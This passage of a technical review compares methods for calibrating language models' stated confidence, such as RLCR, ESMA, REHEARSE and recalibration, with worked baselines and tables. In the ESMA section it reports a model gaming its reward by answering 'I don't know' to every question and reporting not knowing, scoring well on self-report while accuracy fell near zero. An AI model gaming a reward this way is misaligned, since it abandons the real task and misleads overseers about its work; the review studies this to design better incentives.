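In the training domains, ECE fell by 0.57 on average and AUROC rose by 0.17, while accuracy did not change significantly. In the three new domains, on average, ECE fell by only 0.03 and AUROC rose by only 0.05.

The largest fall in ECE, from 0.75 to 0.04, was on GSM8K under unusual conditions. The model had to give a bare whole number as its answer, and the researchers had removed many of the questions on which it was consistent. Before training, it got only 21% right while stating about 96% confidence on average. The size of the fall reflects that starting point as much as the training.

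The results look more modest when measured by metacognitive information, which Steyvers and colleagues compute from confidence groups. On MMLU-Pro the trained model had an ECE of 0.05, yet knowing its confidence removed only 8% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right. Some of the rise in this measure on TriviaQA may come from a wider spread of reported confidence, since the untrained model's usual values fall into only two of the groups.

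Training on a single subject did not always transfer well. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on TriviaQA, its ECE on GSM8K improved from 0.75 to 0.38 but its accuracy fell from 21% to 6%, so ECE alone would make the training look successful.

### Stating confidence and comparing questions

If training gives a model better access to its own uncertainty, the benefit should appear in more than one kind of report. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which the model is given two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. They scored how often it chose the question it then answered correctly, counting only pairs in which it got one right and one wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance, as with AUROC.

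Training on this task raised the score by 0.05 in both the training domains and new ones. The improvement did not carry over to stated confidence, where AUROC changed by −0.02 and ECE by 0.00 in the new domains. Training on stated confidence did not help the model compare questions either, with an average change of 0.00.

In the new domains, training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks gave its stated confidence an AUROC 0.03 higher and an ECE 0.04 lower than training on stated confidence alone. The Llama model showed similar gains, but joint training made it worse at choosing the question on which its sampled answers agreed more often.

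Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. The evidence supports that conclusion for these two tasks, but training can carry over to some other changes of format. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages and then asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, its average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model. Converting a percentage into a word is probably much easier than comparing two questions.

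### Asking whether the model knows the answer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* replaces numerical confidence with a yes-or-no question. In one conversation the model answers a TriviaQA question. In another, with no access to that answer, it says whether it knows the answer. The outcome measure is

Type 2 d′ = z(share of right answers with "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with "yes")

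Type 2 d′ applies the ordinary d′ formula to the yes-or-no reports. Unlike meta-d′, it doesn't adjust for task performance, but it does account for a general tendency to report yes. Gemini 3 Flash gave a yes report on 96% of questions and got 93% right, so its reports agreed with the outcome 91% of the time, but its type 2 d′ was only 0.68.

The training method, ESMA, is an evolution strategy. It creates many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy on both conversations, and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a correct yes or no.

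When an experiment gave no point for right answers, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question and to report that it didn't know. Its self-reports were excellent, but its accuracy was near zero, which shows that the loophole RLCR closes is a practical danger. ESMA's combined reward only partly fixes the incentive. If the model says no when asked whether it knows the answer, it earns one point whether its answer is right or wrong, so the reward gives it no reason to try on questions where it has less than an even chance. RLCR's expected reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right, so it always favours the answer more likely to be right.

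| Model | Accuracy | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma3-4B | 46.5% → 55.6% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 53.7% → 55.6% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

The result for the smallest Qwen model is the easiest to interpret because the model's accuracy barely changed. Before training, it answered yes for 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. After training, the first figure was still 58% but the second had fallen to 23%, so the model had become much better at recognising questions that it would get wrong.

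The untrained model already had some of this information. AUROC computed from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" was 0.67 before training and 0.75 after. Assuming bell curves of equal width, those values correspond to a d′ of about 0.63 and 0.96. More than half of the rise in d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 may therefore reflect replies that made better use of the existing probabilities, and the rest an improvement in the probabilities. Standard reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm also achieved much of the gain, reaching 0.70 on the same model.

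Several controls make it unlikely that the model learned only a habit specific to TriviaQA. In one, the smallest Qwen model learned invented facts before ESMA training on ordinary trivia. Its type 2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had not been trained to judge whether it knew them. In another control, type 2 d′ rose on all three of the other question sets tested. On one of these, Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's type 2 d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, while agreement between whether it said it knew the answer and whether it answered correctly fell from 83% to 62%. Agreement was high before training largely because the model got most questions wrong and usually said it did not know the answer.

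The paper also reports results for a method that trains for calibration. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it reduced ECE from 73.3% to 2.1% but raised type 2 d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. The starting ECE is hard to reconcile with the model's 36% accuracy, because a model with that accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 64%. The 73.3% probably comes from a different prompt or set of graded answers.

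### Prompting with a record of past mistakes

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, try to improve a model's confidence estimates without any training. The model first plays a 50-question game based on TruthfulQA, scored with a version of the log score. With four options, a right answer at 90% confidence earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The researchers then put a record of the game, including a label such as "overconfident", before every test question, followed by the instruction to think step by step.

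The researchers tested four models on MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, with 500 questions per dataset in each of five runs. They also tried the two parts of the prompt separately, which gives these averages:

| Prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.311 |
| Game record only | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.288 | 0.279 |
| Step-by-step instruction only | 0.778 | 0.692 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
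| Both | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

Fang and colleagues report a 58% reduction in average ECE, from 0.311 to 0.130. The step-by-step instruction alone accounts for 80% of that reduction, largely by improving the answers. On GSM8K, the full prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 13% to 82% and lowered its ECE from 0.83 to 0.11. Adding the game record lowers average ECE by a further 0.036 but also slightly lowers AUROC.

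The game's scoring rule also seems unlikely to matter much. The researchers compared the log score with a rule that adds c − 1/4 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. They describe both rules as strictly proper, but the second is not. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score under that rule is (2p − 1)(c − 1/4), which rises with c whenever p exceeds one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore claim as much confidence as the game allows. Despite this flaw, the average ECE differed by only 0.011 between the rules. The models may have been responding to the label marking them as overconfident rather than to the score.

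### When the target is the model's own uncertainty

MetaFaith, another prompting method, aims at faithful calibration. Its score measures how well a model's stated uncertainty matches its internal uncertainty, not whether its answers are right. On MMLU-Pro, answers that a model gives eight times out of ten could be right only 35% of the time. A model that stated 80% confidence in those answers would be perfectly faithful but 45 points overconfident.

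To measure how far apart the two targets can be, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini a second time to state the raw agreement between its sampled answers, without converting it into accuracy. AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, 0.37 instead of 0.04 on GSM8K and 0.23 instead of 0.08 on TriviaQA. A gain in faithfulness can be useful to someone who wants to know how consistent a model's answers are, but it cannot be converted into a gain in ECE, so MetaFaith's results are not on the same scale as the others.

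### Which gains can be compared

Similar gains reported in different studies may not be comparable. ESMA raised the smallest Qwen model's AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.08, and Steyvers and colleagues raised GPT-4.1-mini's by the same amount. However, ESMA measured confidence as the model's probability of saying "yes" in a separate conversation, while Steyvers and colleagues used a percentage the model stated with its answer. The studies also used different models and selections of questions.

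RLCR and ConfTuner both used HotpotQA and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, but their respective gains of 0.34 and 0.21 do not show which method is better, because the experiments differed in other ways. RLCR started from the version without instruction training, used questions with missing paragraphs, and took ordinary reinforcement learning as its baseline. ConfTuner started from the instruction-trained version, and its baseline was that same model before ConfTuner training.

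Lee and Lee ran both RL-ARC and RLCR, the only two of these methods that have been compared directly. In their tests, RLCR's ECE in mathematics was 0.22, against 0.10 in the original RLCR paper, partly because the new test included harder competition problems. The last column of the table lists the comparisons that hold the model and test questions fixed.

| Method | Model | Training data | Test data | Score | Baseline | Baseline → result | Direct comparisons |
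|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA, modified | HotpotQA, modified | ECE | Ordinary RL | 0.37 → 0.03 | Classifiers, probe, answer probability |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Three maths sets | ECE | Ordinary RL | 0.26 → 0.10 | Classifiers, probe, answer probability |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | Six maths sets | ECE | RLCR, rerun | 0.22 → 0.18 | RLCR, ordinary RL |
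| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | ECE | Untrained model | 0.48 → 0.04 | SaySelf, LACIE |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | ECE | Untrained model | 0.63 → 0.42 | SaySelf, LACIE |
| Consistency targets | GPT-4.1-mini | TriviaQA, filtered | TriviaQA, filtered | ECE | Untrained model | 0.41 → 0.08 | Raw agreement as target |
| ESMA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | Type 2 d′ | Untrained model | 0.20 → 0.93 | GRPO and other training methods |
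| REHEARSE | Average of four | None; 50 game questions | MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA, GSM8K | ECE | Direct question | 0.31 → 0.13 | Step-by-step and other prompts |

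## Comparisons with stronger baselines

Several of the largest gains in the training experiments start from a model that rates nearly every answer as certain, which is easy to improve on. To find out what the training itself contributed, researchers have to compare it with a simpler method that might have done as well. RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and calibrated confidence, is a good test case because Damani and colleagues published enough numbers for readers to add the missing comparisons.

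### RLCR against a constant

On HotpotQA the Brier score was 0.37 for the confidence stated after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 for RLCR, a fall of 43%. But the RLCR model got 62.1% of the questions right, so a constant forecaster that always stated 62.1% would have had a Brier score of

0.621 × (1 − 0.621) = 0.235

and RLCR's Brier skill score is

1 − 0.21 / 0.235 = 0.11

The published score has only two decimals, so the true value could be between 0.205 and 0.215, which puts the skill score between 0.09 and 0.13. Most of the 43% improvement therefore comes from the weak starting point. If the ordinary model had stated 63% confidence, its own accuracy, for every answer, its Brier score would have dropped from 0.37 to 0.233, which is about 85% of the reported improvement.

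The rest is real discrimination. RLCR's ECE of 0.03 suggests a squared calibration error of only about 0.001, so its resolution must be about 0.026. This means that accuracy at a given confidence level typically differs from the overall 62% by about 16 percentage points, compared with 30 for the discriminating model in the earlier example.

The same calculation for the other methods gives these results on HotpotQA:

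| Model | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecaster | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.235 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary RL, either classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.233 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Calibration reward only | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.236 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary RL, probe | 63.0% | 0.24 | 0.233 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary RL, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.233 | −0.54 |
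| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.233 | −0.59 |
| OLMo-2-7B | RLCR | 61.3% | 0.24 | 0.237 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 61.8% | 0.28 | 0.236 | −0.19 |

The third row is a model first trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and then with a reward for its confidence alone. Its ECE is 0.08, compared with 0.37, but its AUROC is 0.53 and its Brier score matches the constant forecaster's to within rounding, so it learned little more than its average accuracy from the confidence training. RLCR itself did no better than a constant forecaster on OLMo-2 and did worse on Qwen3, although ECE fell in both cases (from 0.38 to 0.09 and from 0.36 to 0.23).

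Out of domain, the result depends on which constant one uses. A constant set to the accuracy on each new dataset relies on information that RLCR doesn't have. A fairer opponent carries over the 62.1% from HotpotQA. RLCR's accuracy on the six other datasets averaged 56.2%, so this constant would have had an average Brier score of

0.562 × (1 − 0.621)² + 0.438 × 0.621² = 0.250

RLCR's score of 0.21 is 16% better. For the ordinary model, the carried-over constant scores 0.257, better than either trained classifier (0.27 and 0.32). RLCR is the only method in the main comparison that beats this constant, which is stronger evidence for RLCR than any of the HotpotQA results.

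RLCR's skill would be much lower against a stronger baseline, a constant confidence fitted separately to each dataset. All the methods got about 90% right on CommonsenseQA, so a constant does very well there. This result alone limits the fitted constants' average Brier score to about 0.223, so RLCR's skill against them is at most about 0.06, or 0.08 if the rounding is favourable.

The table's row for answer probability is misleading. The method has a terrible skill score, but on HotpotQA it had the highest AUROC of any method, 0.72 against RLCR's 0.69. Its values were far too high, but they ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's did. Anyone with some graded answers could have corrected the values and kept the ranking, but Damani and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include that option. On the other datasets, RLCR ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60 for answer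 probability.

### Recalibration

Temperature scaling, the simplest kind of recalibration, divides the log-odds of every confidence score by one number T:

log-odds(new) = log-odds(old) / T

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. To turn 95% into 60%, T has to be about 7.3. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope w and a shift b:

log-odds(new) = w · score + b

If the score is already in log-odds, temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with b = 0. Isotonic regression instead fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the grades. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin. Both isotonic regression and histogram binning are more flexible, but *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids them because they overfit easily on small benchmarks.

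The shift matters because temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a positive number, which cannot move a score from one side of 50% to the other. If a model states 90% confidence and is right 20% of the time, temperature scaling can at best lower the stated confidence towards 50%, which leaves a gap of 30 points.

This seems to have happened in an experiment by Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They asked two models with 3 billion parameters a question and then, in a second step, for a confidence between 0 and 99. They traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components inside each model and altered the top ten while the model produced its confidence. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed average, and steering subtracts an adjustable amount of a direction associated with overconfidence. For comparison, the researchers fitted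 four standard recalibration methods on half of the graded answers and tested them on the other half. The ECE results were:

| Model and dataset | Original | Mean ablation | Best steering | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.302 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
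| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 0.555 | 0.374 | 0.103 | 0.016 | 0.304 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling, which fits two parameters, has a lower ECE than either intervention in every row. The difference is small (0.008 against 0.018) on PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure things, but large elsewhere. Platt scaling does better even though the comparison slightly favours steering, because the table shows whichever of several steering strengths did best on the test data. The histogram column is probably less reliable, because binning fitted on about 7,000 MMLU answers should not make ECE worse on 7,000 more of the same kind.

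Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat recalibration. They treat the fall in ECE as evidence that they found the components that cause the overconfidence. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that the altered model judges its answers better. When they raised the steering strength on Llama and PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the confidence had probably become less informative. The figures imply that Llama got about a fifth of the questions right, and at 20% accuracy, always reporting 20% confidence would score 0.16. This suggests that the setting with the best ECE removed nearly all the information in the confidence scores about which answers were right.

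Fine-tuning sometimes does beat recalibration. Xiao and colleagues, who fine-tuned four models that had become overconfident after preference training, also tried temperature scaling on each. They trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on others from the same sources and on a separate set of science questions. ECE for the chosen answer came out as follows:

| Model | Same sources: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned | Science: original | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
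|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On questions from the same sources, fine-tuning had the lower error for all four models, but temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved 79% to 89% of the same reduction for three of them and about half for Llama. On the science questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about level for Llama and worse for Vicuna. Which method does better also depends on the metric. Class-wise ECE uses the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one, and it was lower with temperature scaling than with this fine-tuning method for every model on questions from the same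 sources.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows most clearly that recalibration can reduce ECE without changing any decision or the order of the items by confidence. In the study, six general-purpose models decided whether about 1,400 pieces of text from seven safety datasets should be flagged as harmful. One temperature per model, fitted on half of the items, reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a confidence of 99% becomes about 62%. If a platform sent the less confident half of the items to human reviewers, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remainder would fall from 17% to 8%, while OLMo-2-7B's would still be 25%, even though OLMo had the lower ECE of the two before recalibration. Recalibration does not change these error rates.

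A training study that reports only a lower ECE has not yet shown that training achieves more than temperature or Platt scaling could. There are three reasonable arguments in defense of training.

Recalibration needs graded answers, but so do most of the training methods, which usually need far more of them. Even the interventions of Zhao and colleagues relied on an answer key, because the researchers found the components to intervene on by swapping correct answers in for wrong ones. The need for graded answers is a stronger objection to recalibration as a baseline for methods that can do without them, such as prompting.

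There is stronger evidence that the fitted curve may not transfer to new data. Xiao and colleagues' temperature hardly helped OLMo on the science questions. Lin and colleagues applied Platt scaling to 14 models that repair or revise computer code. When CodeLlama-70B fixed bugs, using a curve fitted on the same benchmark's training data, its ECE was 0.04. When it revised code in response to reviewers' comments, using a curve fitted on an older collection of reviews, its ECE was 0.21. The tasks also differ, so the change of data may not explain the whole increase. But a curve that maps a score to 60% is correct only while answers with that score are right 60% of the time. The same problem affects trained models, as RLCR's out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 shows, so the useful comparison is between the trained model and the recalibrated one on data that neither has seen.

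The last reply is that recalibration doesn't change the model. This hardly matters to someone who wants trustworthy percentages, but it matters a good deal if the model has to express its confidence in ordinary conversation, where nobody will apply a recalibration curve, or if its confidence scores rank the answers poorly. Lin and colleagues report a case of poor ranking in which the average token probability of a code revision barely varies between right and wrong revisions. For several models, Platt scaling turned it into nearly the same confidence for every answer, and they rightly discard ECE in such cases.

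In a less extreme case from the same study, CodeLlama-70B's confidence on bug fixing was measured by the length-adjusted probability of the whole output. After Platt scaling, this measure had an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.24. The model got 40.5% of the fixes right, so always predicting 40.5% would also have scored 0.24. Using the probability of the single least likely token instead gave a slightly higher ECE of 0.04 but a Brier score of 0.20, for a skill score of 0.17. Choosing by ECE would therefore have favored the first confidence measure, even though it was no better than the constant prediction. Switching to the second required no training because both measures use the same token probabilities.

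### Predictors without self-knowledge

A confidence score can have a good AUROC without reflecting anything particular to the model that produced it. Some questions are hard for every model, and a model that had learned only to recognise them would separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. Anyone else who recognised those questions would also predict the model's errors fairly well.

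Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before a model attempted a question, they asked it whether it could answer, yes or no. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to assess its own chances on a question, in a way specific to that model and without trying the question first.

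Moran and Whiting first compared the models' yes-or-no judgements. Two models can agree about which questions are harder and still give different replies, because one says yes more readily. They therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each reply depends on whether a hidden continuous signal passes the model's own threshold, and estimates how closely the models' signals agree. On a general-knowledge set made by removing the passages from SQuAD, a reading test, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models mostly ranked the questions alike but differed in their thresholds. The pattern was weaker for law, and the data for mathematics and programming fit the method's assumptions too poorly to support a conclusion.

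The more direct test compares two models on questions where one said yes and the other said no. Both models saw the same question, so its shared difficulty cancels out. If models can predict their own success, the one that said yes should do better. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no link. Averaged over pairs, it was 0.037 on the SQuAD questions, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Even these small values partly reflect differences in the models' overall accuracy. A weak model that always says no and usually fails, paired with a strong one that always says yes, will produce a positive correlation even if neither can tell which questions it will get right. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the link disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

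On MATH, the link came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length (median τ of 0.129). When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. A user might not care about the distinction, but producing a confidence estimate this way takes more compute.

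They also compared ways of predicting whether one typical model would be right. The first was the model's own judgement, sampled 20 times. The second was the consensus, the average of all the models' single judgements. The others were simple classifiers that counted surface features, such as length and hedging words, in the question alone or in the question together with the reasoning that the model wrote while judging itself. These are the AUROCs:

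| Benchmark | Model | Own judgement | Consensus | Question text | Question and reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SciCode | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD, no passages | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
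| SQuAD, no passages | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The consensus did better than the model's own judgement in six of the seven rows and tied in the other. On MMLU-Pro, a classifier given only the question's wording did as well as GPT-4o's self-assessment.

This doesn't quite prove that the models have no private information. An average over 20 models is less noisy than one model's view and could predict better for that reason alone. A better test would add the model's own judgement to the consensus and check whether the prediction improves. Moran and Whiting also report that the link between shared confidence and shared performance on the SQuAD questions drops from 0.59 to 0.23 once they remove the questions on which nearly all the models agree. But removing the easiest and hardest questions shrinks almost any correlation. In one version of the MATH test, the models succeeded with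 extra help and then judged whether they had needed it. There the link hardly fell, from 0.36 to 0.34.

Moran and Whiting also measured a different judgement from the one that most training methods target. They tested models as released and mostly elicited confidence before the model attempted an answer. RLCR and ConfTuner train the model to state its confidence after it has produced an answer, when it has more information to use. Moran and Whiting's results therefore serve more as a baseline for the training studies than as an evaluation of them. If a trained model's confidence predicts another model's errors as accurately as it predicts its own, the training has taught it which questions are hard.

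Some evidence points the other way. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations, such as whether their reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that some of the relevant information isn't visible from outside. The advantage held on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. Song, Hu and Mahowald replied in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), comparing what models say about sentences with the probabilities they assign to them. A model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a very similar model's. The two results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained for the skill and Song and colleagues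 didn't. Neither study tests whether models know if their answers are correct, which is harder than knowing how they tend to respond.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence may depend instead on whether the answer is its own. They selected cases in which Qwen2.5-3B was confident in a wrong answer and became much less confident when they replaced that answer with the right one. Replacing it with a different wrong answer lowered the model's confidence almost as much (by 7.7 on their internal scale, compared with 8.5 for the right answer). Favoring its own answers is arguably a kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't help in finding errors. Because the researchers selected cases by the model's reaction to the right answer, the finding may not describe its confidence in general.

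Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with classifiers, which are separate models that read the question and the written solution but have no access to the answering model's internal state. The classifiers came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and discriminated better in mathematics, so having the same model solve and judge seems to help only out of domain, where RLCR led. Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers on RLCR's output with the stated confidence removed but the written analysis of uncertainty left in. The analysis helped small classifiers. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well with the ordinary model's solutions, which contain no such analysis, so most of the information it needed was already in the solutions.

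### Equal computation

Many interventions make the model write more. In self-correction, a model answers, criticises its answer and then revises it, which takes roughly three times as much text as answering once. The same computation would buy three separate answers and a majority vote. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent. The majority of three answers is then right with probability

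0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Accuracy rises by almost five points without the model ever judging its own work. The gain is smaller in practice because real errors are rarely independent, but it grows on open-ended questions, where wrong votes tend to be spread across different answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison well known with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that models asked to review their reasoning without outside help did not improve, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Some earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Debate between several copies of a model did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses. A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar conclusion. Prompting alone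 had not produced convincing self-correction in fair tests, except on unusually suitable tasks, but models could correct themselves with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. These findings are about models prompted to review their answers, and developers have since trained reasoning models that check and revise as they go. Moran and Whiting saw this when the models solved problems they had only been asked about. The older results are therefore little guide to what current models can do, but the comparison is still as necessary as before.

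In a newer test, Damani and colleagues sampled several responses per question from the RLCR model and compared ways of choosing among them. Weighting each vote by the stated confidence gave higher average accuracy over seven datasets than a plain majority vote, choosing the single most confident response, or two methods based on the probability of the text. So, with an equal number of samples, the stated confidence added information beyond agreement between the answers.

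However, weighted voting takes more computation than plain voting with the same number of samples. An RLCR response on HotpotQA averages 249 tokens because it includes the written analysis. Without the analysis, the same model uses 113 tokens and is about as accurate (61.7% against 62.1%), and the model from ordinary reinforcement learning uses 92. Plain voting needs neither the analysis nor the confidence, so the tokens used for ten weighted votes would be enough for 22 plain votes from the same model. Damani and colleagues don't report which would be more accurate.

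The evidence on calibration is better. Instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty raised its output to 224 tokens, nearly as many as RLCR's, but barely lowered its ECE. Extra text at test time therefore cannot explain RLCR's low ECE, although temperature or Platt scaling might still have matched it without extra tokens.

None of these studies compared stated confidence with agreement between sampled answers using the same amount of compute. Moran and Whiting came close when they sampled each model's estimate of its chance of success 20 times. If a reasoning model solves the problem before giving its estimate, sampling 20 answers would take about as much compute. Comparing the estimates with the share of answers that agree would show whether asking for an estimate adds anything to simply trying the question.

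## Experiments that keep the answers fixed and change the measurement

A fixed-answer experiment shows how much a score depends on the way it is measured. Researchers collect a model's answers once, then change one choice in the measurement protocol, such as the prompt, the grading rule or the metric. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the score must come from that choice. Comparing two models or training methods can't isolate this effect, because the answers differ along with the confidence.

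### The same answer in three prompts

Earlier studies disagreed on whether verbalized confidence or token confidence better predicts correctness, and Kim and Kang used this design to compare them. They tested five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU and SciQ (a set of science questions). Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 answers. For each question, the model wrote a short guess and a probability that it was correct. A program marked the guess right if it contained an accepted answer or was part of one.

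The token confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. These probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang therefore placed each finished answer in three contexts and read its probability in each:

- In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply begins with the answer itself.
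- In the "Answer:" context, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply begins with "Answer:".
- The "Guess:" context is the prompt that originally produced the answer, including the request for a probability.

The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" context | 0.297 | 0.549 |
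| Token, "Guess:" context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of verbalized confidence was 0.134 higher than the token AUROC in the bare context and 0.055 lower in the "Guess:" context. The token AUROC was higher in the "Guess:" context than in the bare context in all 20 combinations. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the prompt must have changed how the answers ranked, not just raised all the scores together.

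The average ECE of token confidence hardly changes between contexts because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. Mean token confidence was 0.15 in the bare context and 0.73 in the "Guess:" context. That increase would cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.55 to 0.03 for a model that gets 70% of its answers right, but widen it from 0.15 to 0.43 for a model that gets 30% right. On average, the difference in ECE between verbalized and token confidence shifted by 0.287, almost as much as its average size in the bare context, 0.304. The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, and in all eight the 95% confidence intervals supported a different signal in each context.

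Most of the shift comes from the instruction to answer briefly. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the reply changed the AUROC difference only from 0.134 to 0.153, but asking for only a short guess changed it to −0.019. A chat model given a bare question would probably begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability there even if the model is confident in it. When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, the shift to the "Guess:" context fell to 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the intervals no longer supported any reversal. The larger figures therefore overstate the risk for studies whose prompts already ask for a short answer. The AUROC shift was also small (0.043) when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. Using a larger model does not seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as large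 in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Published comparisons differ in whether the prompt asks for confidence. Kim and Kang reviewed fifteen methods from twelve studies and found a stated context for eleven. Six of those read the probability under a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five under one that did.

### Which choices matter most

Kim and Kang varied three other choices. They replaced the lenient grading rule with exact match, used the probability of the first token instead of the average over all tokens, and tried three other estimators of ECE. The table gives the average change in the difference between verbalized and token confidence. The grading rule row omits TruthfulQA, where exact match accepted fewer than 5% of answers.

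| Choice | ECE, bare context | ECE, "Guess:" context | AUROC, bare context | AUROC, "Guess:" context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context (bare to "Guess:") | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Grading rule | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
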